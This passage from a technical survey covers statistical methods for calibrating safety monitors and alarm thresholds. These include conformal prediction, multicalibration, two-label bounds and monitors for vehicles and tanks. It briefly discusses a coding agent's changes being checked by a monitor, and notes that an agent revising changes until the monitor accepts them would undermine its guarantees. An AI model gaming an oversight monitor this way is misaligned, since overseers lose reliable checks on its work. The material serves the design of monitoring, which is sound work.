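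The 2026 draft of *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* lists two ways to relax the target: binning the inputs and "blurring" the probability. Barber similarly suggests aiming for a smoothed version of π(x). But a bound on a smoothed probability is a bound on an average, so it can be too high for an unusual case among safe neighbours.

### Groups named in advance

The company can list the groups it worries about, such as migrations or changes to login code, before looking at the labels, and then compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each. The guarantee works as it does for score bins, and the union bound holds even if the groups overlap. With 20 groups and δ = 0.05, showing that a group is 99% safe requires 597 cases from that group without a failure. If migrations make up 1% of changes, the company would have to label about 60,000 changes to find 597 of them, unless it seeks out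 migrations. Splitting each group into ten score bins raises the requirement to 826 cases without a failure in each combination of group and bin.

A change that belongs to two groups has two bounds, and even the smaller one may be too high for that change. For example, 95% of migrations and 95% of login changes could be safe while most migrations of the login database fail. If that combination matters, the company has to list it as a separate group.

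Multicalibration extends this idea to very large collections of groups. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, describe it as calibration within every group at once. If g(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, a predictor f is multicalibrated when

E[g(x) × (y − v) | f(x) = v] ≈ 0

for every group in the collection and every predicted value v, where y is the label. The standard algorithm repeatedly searches for a group on which the predictions are off and corrects them.

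How much protection this gives depends on how much error the "≈" allows. The usual definition averages each group's error over the whole population rather than over the group. With a tolerance of 0.001, predictions can therefore still be overconfident by ten points for a combination of group and predicted value that holds 1% of all cases. Smaller groups need a smaller tolerance, which requires more data. Multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires only the average prediction in each group to be right, needs a number of cases proportional to one over the tolerance squared. The exponent is considerably higher for full multicalibration, and with more than two possible labels, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of labels.

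Gopalan and colleagues propose conditions between the two. Suppose every case in a group has a true probability of 0.9, and a predictor reports 1.0 for half of them and 0.8 for the rest. The average is right, so the predictor is multiaccurate. Their second-level condition, E[g(x) × f(x) × (y − f(x))] ≈ 0, rules out this predictor. It implies that the average of f(x)² in each group is at most the average of π(x)², so the predictions can't be more extreme on average than the true probabilities.

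Gopalan and colleagues say this prevents overconfidence, in the looser sense of the word. If half of a group has a true probability of 0.8 and the other half 1.0, a predictor that reports 0.9 for everyone satisfies even full multicalibration for that group, although its prediction is 0.1 too high for half of the members. In world B, the same constant prediction is multicalibrated for every collection of groups that doesn't help separate harmful migrations from harmless ones.

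### Two labels for the same input

A second, independent label for each input distinguishes the two worlds, because the two labels disagree for 18% of migrations in world A and never disagree in world B.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this to bound π(x) without assuming anything about its shape. Suppose a model predicts p for some input. With one label, the expected squared error is

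E[(y − p)²] = (π − p)² + π(1 − π).

The first term is the model's error, but nobody can separate it from the second, which is the unavoidable randomness of the label. With two independent labels,

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)] = (π − p)²,

and the randomness cancels. For p = 0.9, the average of this product is 0 in world A and 0.09 in world B.

Their procedure needs a model that outputs a probability p and an estimate v of its own squared error. It also needs a calibration set of N inputs with two labels each:

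1. Choose a small floor ε, and replace any v below ε with ε.
2. For each calibration input, compute s = (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) / v.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound γ on the average of s, allowing an error probability of δ.
4. For a new input, report p plus or minus √(γv/β), where β is the share of inputs for which the interval may be wrong.

If the model underestimates its errors, s is large on average and γ widens every interval. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the true probability for a random new input is less than √(γv/β) from p with probability at least 1 − β. This holds for any model and any data distribution, as long as the label is binary, the calibration inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the new one, and each input's two labels are independent given that input. A cautious user can take the lower end of the interval as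 the probability. Johnson and colleagues think a one-sided version could be slightly tighter, but they prove it only for models that already predict pairs of labels with perfect calibration.

They tried the procedure on an artificial problem with one input feature and known probabilities, using a million calibration inputs, δ = 0.05 and a floor of ε = 0.02². With β = 0.05, this floor makes the margin at least nine percentage points when γ is 1, which is roughly its value for a model that estimates its errors well. Lowering the floor to 0.001² made γ so large that the intervals became very wide. Raising it to 0.5² gave every input an interval of the same width, because the floor overrode the model's error estimates.

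The method used in step 3 also affects the bound. Suppose that every change is harmless with probability 0.99 and the model predicts exactly that. With a million pairs and both error allowances at 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 22 points and a lower bound of 0.77, which is worse than the 0.80 that Markov's inequality gives from single labels. An approximate calculation that uses the actual spread of the products gives a margin of about two points and a bound of 0.97. Johnson and colleagues found in their own tests that a newer interval, based on betting strategies, was considerably tighter than Hoeffding's.

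The model's estimate v can also come from pairs. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict the first label, and then the second with the first in view. If seeing the first label improves the second prediction, the model didn't have the right probability to begin with, and the size of the improvement gives v. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that each have more than 50 human labels, so the true share of people choosing each label is nearly known. The harder version adds extra classes and scrambles the centre of each image:

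| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, using their disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

When the task became harder, the eight networks' error nearly tripled, but the disagreement among them did not change. This experiment tested the models' own estimates, not the adjusted intervals.

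Two labels per input still reveal only the average and the spread of the true probabilities among inputs that the model can't tell apart. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that k labels per input would reveal k such quantities, and so allow tighter bounds. The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs, so the permitted errors may fall mainly on the cases with the highest predictions. A user who cares about those cases can define them as a group in advance and run the procedure on them separately.

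### Where second labels come from

Second labels are easiest to get when people supply them. For example, a company can send each change to two randomly chosen reviewers who don't confer. But π(x) is then the probability that a random reviewer approves the change, not that the change is harmless. Engineers can also get two labels from a simulator by running it twice from the same state with fresh randomness.

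The two labels must be independent given the input. If both test runs happen on the same faulty server, their labels will tend to agree. The products in step 2 will then be too large on average, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. Labels that tend to disagree are more dangerous, because the products are then too small on average and the intervals may be too narrow. This happens if the company always pairs a strict reviewer with a lenient one.

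Anything that both labels share also counts as part of the input, even if the model can't see it. Johnson and colleagues used this in a simulated world where an agent can take a shortcut across a frozen lake, part of which is unsafe. The expert demonstrations always avoid the unsafe part, but the model sees its location only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair came from the same lake, so when the location was hidden, one expert's path helped predict the other's. The researchers rejected any path whose predicted probability changed by more than about 5% in this way. This left only paths around the lake when the location was hidden, but allowed crossings when it was visible. Even then, the rule occasionally rejected safe ones.

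For many outcomes, a second label is impossible to get or adds no information. A patient has a particular operation only once. A code change that always breaks the database will break it again on a second run, so its true probability of being harmless is 0, and the only correct lower bound on that probability is 0.

Zhao and Ermon suggest compensating people who base decisions on forecasts they can't verify. In their example, a treatment gains Alice $10 if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if it works and to receive $6 if it doesn't, so she ends up with $4 either way, which is her average gain if the forecast is right. If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts so that the forecaster's losses average out to zero over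 many customers, even if some customers try to exploit the scheme. The scheme protects people only against losses that money can compensate for, which excludes most of the harms a safety monitor is meant to prevent.

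## Setting an alarm threshold with a bounded miss rate

A driver-assistance system has to decide when to sound an alarm, but it doesn't have to tell the driver how likely a collision is. Engineers can therefore leave the scores uncalibrated and look for a threshold that keeps missed dangers rare. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with only about 30 examples of danger.

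The system predicts the paths of nearby cars, and its score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, so a low score means danger. The engineers collect situations in which another car came too close and look up the score the system gave each one in advance. The alarm sounds whenever a score is at or below the threshold, so a miss is a dangerous situation with a score above the threshold.

Suppose the engineers have 30 examples of dangerous situations and set the threshold at the highest score among them, which belongs to the example that looked least alarming. The alarm misses the next dangerous situation only if it scores higher than all 30. If the 31 situations are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%, however bad the predictions are.

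With n examples, the same threshold has a miss rate of up to 1 in n + 1, so guaranteeing 5% takes at least 19 examples. With 18, the limit is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so the system can guarantee 5% only by sounding the alarm all the time, unless it randomises. Even with randomising, Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based on the order of the scores can't guarantee a miss rate of ε with a false-alarm rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε. With ten examples and a 5% target, that minimum is 45%, and getting near it means sounding the alarm at random in 45% of cases, whatever their scores.

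The researchers tested the method on two collections of recorded drives, with roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples in each. The miss rates stayed within the guaranteed limit, and in one collection fewer than 1% of the safe situations set off the alarm. In another test, the alarm was used to predict when a robot would fail to pick up an object. At a miss rate of 5%, it gave false alarms for 11% of the good grasps. Even when the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the alarm sounded for 90 to 95% of the good grasps.

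The 3.2% is a marginal guarantee, which means it is an average over possible sets of 30 examples. If the examples are independent, 21% of those sets produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of dangers. Luo and colleagues argue that a PAC guarantee would take far more data. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they calculate that a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence takes about 600 examples. The exact binomial calculation gives only 59, about three times the minimum of 19 for a marginal guarantee.

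But the PAC guarantee needs independent examples, while the marginal one needs only each new situation to be exchangeable with the examples. The marginal guarantee therefore allows new situations to be related to each other, as they are when they come from the same drive, and the misses may then cluster. Clustering matters little to a driver who will face one or two such situations in a lifetime, but more to a company with a large fleet. As evidence that clustering is mild, Luo and colleagues report that, with ε set to 6%, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 over 100 random splits of one dataset. They call this variance very low, but it equals a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a miss rate near 10% would not be unusual, although some of the spread probably comes from small test sets.

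### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

The ranking argument comes from conformal prediction, which usually outputs a set of labels instead of an alarm:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input. One minus the model's probability for the label is a common choice.
2. Compute this score for the n calibration cases, using their true labels, and sort the results.
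3. Take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than that value.

The score of the new case's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. With 99 cases and ε = 0.05, k is 95. If k is larger than n, the set must contain every label.

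The warning system uses a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrated on unsafe cases alone, and sounds the alarm whenever the prediction set includes "unsafe". Because the calibration uses no safe cases, the guarantee still holds if unsafe cases become more or less common. The engineers can also collect extra unsafe examples, as long as these resemble the dangers that drivers will meet.

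Some errors are a matter of degree. A program that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images may find 80% of a polyp's pixels and miss the rest. Conformal risk control bounds the average of such a loss, provided that the loss has a known maximum B and never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, review the method. With n calibration cases, it picks the least cautious setting at which

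(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. To see why, suppose the engineers also knew the next case's loss at every setting. They could pick the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Each of these cases was equally likely to be the next one, so the next case's expected loss at that setting would be at most α. In practice the engineers don't know the next case's loss, so the rule uses the maximum, B, in its place. The resulting setting is never less cautious than the hypothetical one, and extra caution can't increase the loss.

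For an alarm, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 30 dangerous examples, the left side is 1/31 if the alarm misses none of them and 2/31, or 6.5%, if it misses one. A limit of 5% therefore allows no misses in the calibration set, so the threshold is again the highest score.

### How likely is danger when no alarm sounds?

It is easy to mistake a 5% miss rate for a 5% chance of danger when the alarm is silent. The miss rate m is the share of dangerous situations in which no alarm sounds. The chance of danger during silence also depends on the false-alarm rate f and on the base rate b, the share of all situations that are dangerous:

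Pr(danger | no alarm) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

For an alarm with 5% misses and 20% false alarms, this gives:

| Base rate of danger | How often the alarm sounds | Chance of danger in silence | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 0.06% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 50% | 58% | 5.9% | 83% |

An alarm can also meet its target miss rate even if its silence is uninformative. An alarm that sounds at random in 95% of cases misses only 5% of dangers. But if 20% of all cases are dangerous, 20% of the cases where it stays silent are dangerous too.

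The company with the coding agent accepts any change that doesn't trigger its monitor's alarm. If a new version of the agent makes 20% of its changes harmful instead of 1%, and the new harmful changes resemble the old ones, the miss rate stays at 5%, but the share of harmful changes among those accepted rises from 0.06% to 1.5%.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found a related confusion in control engineering, where several papers had used a PAC version of conformal prediction to certify that a system is rarely unsafe. If the nonconformity score is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, the method can return either "safe" or "safe or unsafe". The guarantee concerns how often the answer covers enough of the possible outcomes, so the method can satisfy it by returning the uninformative "safe or unsafe"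 often enough. The guarantee doesn't limit the rate of unsafe runs when the method returns "safe". A Clopper–Pearson bound calculated from the number of unsafe runs does limit that rate.

### Why the choice of threshold needs a correction

Researchers call the error rate among accepted cases the selective risk. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that conformal risk control can't bound it directly, because a more cautious threshold can make it worse. If a system accepts ten answers and one is wrong, a stricter threshold that rejects only one of the correct answers raises the error rate from 10% to about 11%.

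Their own method therefore guarantees control of the error rate only in the limit of a very large calibration set. With a target of 15%, its error rate averaged 14.3% on conversational questions, of which it answered 46%, and 13.8% on medical questions, of which it answered 59%.

If the threshold is fixed in advance, a Clopper–Pearson upper bound computed from the errors among the accepted calibration cases gives a guarantee for finite data. But if engineers try many thresholds and keep the most permissive one that passes, it may have passed by luck, as with the early exit from the image classifier.

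*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares two remedies. In the system it studies, a language model samples 32 solutions to each mathematical problem. Another model translates the most common answers into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and a program tries to prove them. The system accepts a proved answer if three measures of how well the translations and proofs cover the sampled answers each reach a cutoff, and otherwise abstains. The researchers consider 125 combinations of cutoffs.

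The two remedies for choosing bins also work here. The researchers can divide the error probability δ among all 125 combinations, so that the bound on the selective risk holds for whichever one they choose. Or they can choose the combination on a separate development set, then use all of δ for a single bound computed on the calibration set.

The choice of remedy affected how often the system could meet its target, a selective risk of 15% with δ = 0.05. When δ is divided among 125 combinations, each combination needs at least 49 accepted answers without an error, whereas a single bound needs 19. The calibration set had 151 problems, and the program found a proof for only about 28% of them, or roughly 42. The corrected bounds could therefore hardly have succeeded even if every accepted answer had been right. They failed on all 20 random splits of the data, while the single bound succeeded on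 12. With a better translator, which raised the share of problems with a proof to 79%, the corrected bounds succeeded on 17 splits and the single bound on all 20.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Learn-then-Test doesn't need a correction for every threshold or a separate development set. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) uses it to select lung-cancer patients who are likely to survive the next few months, for example for a trial of milder treatment. At most 10% of the selected patients should die within that time. A model predicts each patient's chance of survival, and Learn-then-Test uses 1,000 calibration patients to set the minimum predicted chance for selection.

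They compare three ways of choosing among 200 thresholds, each meant to keep the risk within 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets:

- Pointwise bounds: compute a separate 90% upper bound on the risk at each threshold, and pick the lowest threshold whose bound is under 10%. This has no correction for the search.
- Uniform bounds: do the same with wider bounds that hold at all thresholds together.
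- Learn-then-Test: start at a strict threshold, lower it step by step in an order fixed beforehand, and stop just before the first one whose bound exceeds 10%.

In Learn-then-Test, each bound can use the whole error probability. The procedure can select a threshold whose true risk is above 10% only if the bound is too low at the first such threshold in the fixed order. That threshold's position doesn't depend on the calibration data, so its bound is too low with probability at most 10%. The argument doesn't require the risk to rise steadily as the threshold falls, so it works for selective risk. Sesia and Svetnik run the procedure from two starting points and allot half of the error probability to each.

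The first experiment simulated survival times for real patients, so the true risks were known. With pointwise bounds, the risk at three months was above 10% in about 19% of cases, almost twice the permitted rate. The other two methods stayed within the permitted rate, although their bounds rely on large-sample approximations because some patients leave the records before their outcome is known.

On the real records, the rules selected these numbers of patients out of 1,000, on average:

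| Rule | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise bounds | 788 | 446 | 76 | 5 |
| Uniform bounds | 705 | 195 | 9 | 2 |
| Learn-then-Test | 740 | 346 | 17 | 0 |
| Control on average | 874 | 570 | 140 | 17 |

At three months, Learn-then-Test selected many more patients than the uniform bounds did. However, one noisy estimate early in the order can stop it too soon, and with small calibration sets it selected fewer patients than the uniform bounds did.

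The last row shows a conformal method that limits the average share of deaths among the selected patients, counting that share as zero when it selects nobody. This average can be misleading. Sesia and Svetnik imagine 100 groups of patients. In 90 of them the method selects nobody, and in the other ten every selected patient dies. The average share is then 10%, exactly on target.

They added a safeguard that selects nobody when selections look too unlikely, but a milder form of the problem remained in the real data. At nine months, the method selected anyone in only 30% of the splits, and 12% to 26% of those patients died, a range that reflects the unknown outcomes. Counting the empty selections as zero brought the average down to 4 to 8%. They recommend the high-probability methods when a rule is likely to select few people.

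### Thresholds that adapt to the input

A single threshold can meet its target miss rate on average even if the miss rate varies widely between inputs. Suppose half of all colonoscopy images are easy and half are hard, and at some threshold the program misses 2% of the polyp pixels in the easy ones and 18% in the hard ones. The average is 10%, as required, but patients with hard images get much less protection.

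ReCIRC, the method of Marcondes e Resende and colleagues, is designed to even out the risk between easy and hard images. It uses separate training data to estimate how the expected loss on each image falls as the threshold becomes more cautious. The engineers then use ordinary conformal risk control to set a common risk budget instead of a common threshold, and each image gets the threshold at which its estimated loss falls to that budget. If the estimates are accurate, easy and hard images both end up with a risk near 10%. If they are wrong, hard images may still have a higher risk, but the guarantee for the average holds.

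On polyp images, the usual method missed far more pixels in the hardest images than in the easiest, while ReCIRC's miss rate stayed near 10% throughout. ReCIRC also had the lowest average risk in the worst-off group in all eight settings tested. Its guarantee is still marginal, as expected given the limits on single-case bounds.

*Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives each input its own upper bound on the loss. It fits a model that predicts the whole distribution of the loss for a given input, such as the error in a predicted price. For each calibration case, it then finds the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the actual loss fell. If 95% of the losses fell at or below the 97th percentile, the bound for a new input is the 97th percentile of its predicted distribution. The next loss is within its bound with probability at least 95%, even if the model is poor.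 Predicting the loss also catches errors that a measure of noise would miss, such as those of a straight line fitted to curved data, which can be badly wrong where the data have little noise.

A user who can't tolerate losses above τ accepts an input only if its bound is at most τ. An accepted input with a larger loss must have exceeded its bound, so

Pr(accepted and loss above τ) ≤ 5%.

This limits the share of all inputs that the user accepts and that have a loss above τ, not the selective risk. If the rule accepts 20% of inputs, up to a quarter of those could have a loss above τ. Barreto and colleagues also give a version that bounds the selective risk with high probability, using an additional validation set.

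### When an optimiser picks the case

All these thresholds assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and searching for cases that pass can break this assumption. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in engineering design, where a learned model of a safety constraint, such as the minimum pressure in a water network, replaces a slow simulator. Engineers add a conformal safety margin and let an optimiser find the cheapest design that passes. The optimiser often picks designs whose safety the learned model overestimates, because those designs are cheap. In the experiments, a margin that was large enough for about 90% of random designs was large enough for as few as 17% of the designs the optimiser returned.

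Raising the 90% would not solve this in general. Thind and colleagues prove that coverage on random designs puts no limit on the risk of the designs the optimiser returns. Their remedy is to run the optimiser on a sample of problems, check each returned design in the simulator, and calibrate on the results. A coding agent that revises each change until the monitor accepts it would create the same problem, so the company would have to calibrate the monitor on the final versions.

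## Monitors that report the chance of safety in physical systems

When a vehicle can slow down, switch to a backup controller or call for help, a monitor that reports, every second or so, the probability that the vehicle will stay safe is more useful than a yes-or-no alarm. The engineers who build the monitor often have more to work with than a black box's scores, such as equations for how the vehicle moves, a simulator, or a proof that its controller is safe under certain conditions. How much they know determines which kind of monitor they can build and what it can guarantee.

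### Looking up probabilities computed in advance

The chance that a machine stays safe for the next ten steps depends on everything it might do in that time, which usually takes too long to work out while it is running. Cleaveland and colleagues do this work beforehand:

1. Divide the possible states of the system into small boxes.
2. For each box and each control command, find all the boxes that the system could reach in one step.
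3. Simulate the system, record how far its estimated state is from its true one, and tabulate how often each size of error occurs.
4. For each box and command, compute the lowest probability of staying safe for the next T steps, and store it in a table.
5. While the system runs, look up the probability for its estimated state and next command.

The boxes make the table's estimates conservative. For example, if a water tank loses 4.3 units per step and the boxes are one unit wide, a level between 41 and 42 drops to between 36.7 and 37.7, which could be in either of two boxes. The model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such models, uses the worse box at every step.

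The system never knows its state exactly. It could look up its best guess, but that can hide a danger. Suppose a tank is at level 50 with probability 0.9, where the table gives 0.99, and at level 98 with probability 0.1, where the table gives 0.40. The best guess is the average level of about 55, where the table might also give 0.99. The better monitor weights the table's entries by how likely each state is:

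report = Σ Pr(state = s) × table(s, command),

which here gives 0.93.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this weighted report is conservative under the following conditions:

- The table never gives a state a higher chance of safety than it really has.
- The state estimator is calibrated.
- Once the true state is known, the monitor's report carries no further information about safety.

The table is built to be cautious about motion and control, but not about sensor errors. The frequencies of those errors come from simulations, so they describe average behaviour, and it is often unclear which way to shift them to be cautious. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore expect the table to be conservative on average but can't prove it.

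Their definition of a calibrated estimator is also too weak for the proof. It requires only that, whenever the estimator gives a state probability p, the system is in that state in a fraction p of cases. Suppose a tank is low, half full or nearly full equally often, and that these levels have a 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 chance of staying safe. A peculiar estimator always names two levels and gives each 50%:

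| True level | Levels given 50% each | Monitor's report | True chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, half full | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Half full | Half full, nearly full | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Nearly full | Low, nearly full | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each level is correct in half of the cases where the estimator gives it 50%, so the estimator meets the definition. But whenever the monitor reports 0.75, the true chance is 0.5. The proof works if the whole distribution is calibrated, meaning that among all cases with the same reported distribution, the states occur with the reported frequencies. A Bayesian filter, which updates the probability of each state after every sensor reading, has this property if its model of the tank and sensors is correct.

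The case study used two simulated tanks that hold 100 units each and drain constantly. A controller can refill only one at a time, and the sensors are noisy and sometimes wrongly read empty or full. The monitor reports the chance that neither tank will run dry or overflow in the next ten steps. Filling the table meant checking 51,005 starting points, which took about 24 hours on a large server. A tank ran dry or overflowed in 74 of 500 trials, each 50 steps long. In one of those 74, the reported chance of safety began to drop at about step 30, and the tank overflowed at step 42.

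| What the monitor looks up | ECE | ECCE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of the state | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Weighted average over states | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state, for comparison | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

The weighted average has the smallest errors. Its ECCE, the average error in the overconfident direction, is below 0.1 percentage points. A monitor that looks up the true state has no estimation error, so its low ECCE is evidence that the table is mostly conservative.

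These errors are small partly because the task is easy. If the ten readings before each failure count as unsafe, only about 3% of all readings were. A monitor that always reported 0.97 would then have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.029, close to the scores in the table. The AUC is better evidence that the monitor is useful, since a monitor with constant output would have an AUC of 0.5.

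The weighted average distinguished safe from unsafe cases almost as well as the true state did. This surprised Cleaveland and colleagues, who suggest that the distribution of states also indicates how well the estimator will work in the near future. If so, the last condition of their theorem fails. The controller acts on the estimated level, so a poor estimate makes a failure more likely even when the true level is safe. The table averages over periods when the estimator works well and when it works poorly, so its entries would be too high when it works poorly.

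### Predicting safety from camera images

The lookup table needs a model of how the system moves and a manageable number of states. A car steered by a neural network using only camera images may have neither. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) built monitors that predict safety from the images. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) extended the work to newer networks and to small physical race cars.

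The monitor takes the most recent images and, in most versions, the controller's commands, and predicts whether the system will be safe k steps later. Some monitors predict this directly, while others first forecast what the camera will see and then judge whether the forecast looks safe. In 2023 the direct predictors did better over long horizons, but in 2025 the best forecaster, which used a newer type of network, outperformed them on the simulated racing car.

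A plain verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" was unreliable at long range. For the racing car, the 2025 predictors called 17 to 29% of unsafe outcomes safe at a horizon of 60 steps, and 34 to 54% at 180 steps. Mao and colleagues conclude that a probability suits such uncertain systems better. To get one, they try seven ordinary corrections, including isotonic regression and histogram binning, on a calibration set and keep the one with the lowest ECE. They then use a separate validation set to bound the remaining error:

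1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. From one bin, draw N cases at random, with replacement.
3. Compute the gap between their average prediction and the share that were safe, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this M times and sort the M gaps.
5. Take the gap at position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bin's error bound c.
6. For a new case in this bin with prediction g, report the interval from g − c to g + c.

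A new group drawn in the same way has a gap of at most c with probability at least 1 − α, by the ranking argument from conformal prediction.

This guarantee covers the average error of a group of N cases from one bin, not the error for each score or image in the bin. It also covers errors in both directions, although a cautious user needs only a lower bound on the chance of safety. Using the signed error (average prediction minus share of safe cases) in step 3 would give a one-sided bound, which is usually tighter.

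The new group must also come from the same fixed bin of validation cases, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. Redrawing from a bin can't show whether the bin was an unusually safe sample. Suppose a bin holds 50 cases, all safe, with predictions close to 0.99. Every group drawn from it is 100% safe, so c is about 0.01 and the interval runs from 0.98 to 1. If the true frequency is 0.97, a bin of 50 will have no failures 22% of the time, and the interval will then exclude the true frequency. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the same bin is 0.94 at 95% confidence.

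The value of c also depends on N, which the user chooses. In a perfectly calibrated bin with a true frequency of 0.9, c is about 0.06 for groups of 100 and 0.006 for groups of 10,000, because small groups vary more by chance.

The researchers tested the method with α = 0.05 on the following tasks. The ECE columns are for the simplest direct predictor at the longest horizon in the 2025 results:

| Task | What counts as safe | ECE before correction | ECE after | Average bound c | Test errors within the bound |
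|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (simulated) | Staying on the track | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 96.2% |
| Cart pole (simulated) | Keeping a pole within 6° of upright | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 96.1% |
| Donkey car (physical) | Staying in the right-hand lane | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 98.5% |

The errors stayed within the bounds slightly more often than the required 95%. Correction helped least on the physical cars, where the ECE remained more than ten times as high as for the cart pole.

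The racing car's average bound of 0.092 combines very different monitors. In Mao and colleagues' detailed results, the bound averaged about 0.016 for the direct predictors and about 0.24 for the predictors that forecast images first. At 200 steps, one forecasting monitor had a bound of 0.41, so a reported 0.95 chance of safety would guarantee a chance of only 0.54. That monitor's ECE after correction was only 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide bound.

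The conference version, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), gives much smaller average bounds, 0.022 for the racing car and 0.0041 for the cart pole. The cart pole figure may have a misplaced decimal point. The formula in step 5 is also different in that version, with M/2 in place of M. Used as printed, it would pick a value near the middle of the sorted gaps, and the bound would hold only about half the time.

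A Clopper–Pearson bound would suit a cautious user better, because it applies to the true frequency in the bin. The racing car's validation set had 60,000 cases, or 6,000 in each of ten bins. If 97% of a bin's cases were safe, the lower bound would be about 0.964, with 95% confidence for all ten bins at once. Like Mao and colleagues' method, this assumes that the cases are independent.

A step added to the monitor in 2025 helps it handle distorted images, which are common when a network forecasts what the camera will see. The monitor makes several altered copies of each forecast, for example by rotating the image or changing its contrast, then slightly adjusts the network that judges safety so that its predictions for the copies are similar and confident. For distorted racing-car images, this cut the share of unsafe cases judged safe from 53% to 7%. But because the step changes the network's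 outputs and favors confident ones, engineers would have to compute the error bounds with it switched on.

Mao and colleagues also expect the intervals to widen when the car meets an unfamiliar situation. The method doesn't ensure this, because c is fixed for each bin. If the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scene, its prediction falls in a high bin and gets that bin's usual narrow interval.

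### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Ruchkin and colleagues build a separate monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof and combine the monitors' outputs into one probability.

Suppose the proof needs two assumptions, A₁ and A₂. If the proof is correct, the system is safe whenever both hold, and it may also be safe by luck when they don't. For any combined report x, therefore,

Pr(safe | report = x) ≥ Pr(A₁ and A₂ | report = x).

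By the end-to-end theorem for the conservative calibration error (CCE), if the combined monitor overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overstates the chance of safety by at most e.

A similar theorem for ECE also requires that the system is rarely safe when the assumptions fail. Otherwise the monitor would be too pessimistic, which would raise the ECE but not the CCE.

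To calibrate each monitor, Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling on log-odds with a modified penalty. Let a be 1 if the assumption held and 0 if it didn't, and let m be the corrected output. They choose the curve that minimises

−Σ [(1 − λ) a ln m + λ (1 − a) ln(1 − m)].

With λ = 0.5, this is ordinary Platt scaling. With λ = 0.8, confidence in an assumption that failed counts four times as much as doubt about one that held.

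The effect is easy to work out when the curve can fit the data perfectly. The best output for a true frequency c is then

m = (1 − λ)c / ((1 − λ)c + λ(1 − c)).

For λ = 0.8, this divides the odds by four, so a true frequency of 0.90 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.96. But real data rarely follow an S-curve exactly, and the output is still overconfident wherever the fitted curve is too high by more than this margin. The weighting also does not account for how small the calibration set is.

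### What the product rule guarantees

The simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply their outputs, M₁ × M₂. This would be exactly right if both were perfectly calibrated and the two assumptions were independent. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound under slightly different conditions:

- Among cases with the same combined report, A₁ and A₂ are independent.
- Once a monitor's own output is known, the combined report carries no further information about its assumption.
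- The monitors' outputs are never wrong by more than e₁ and e₂.

Then

Pr(A₁ and A₂ | report = x) ≥ max(0, x − e₁) × max(0, x − e₂),

and, as long as e₁ + e₂ is at most 1, the CCE is at most

(1 + e₁ + e₂)² / 4 − e₁e₂.

Even for two perfect monitors, with e₁ = e₂ = 0, this guarantees only a CCE of at most 0.25. When the monitor reports 0.5, the first formula gives a minimum of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap, x − x², is smaller for high reports. At 0.95, the guaranteed minimum is 0.9025.

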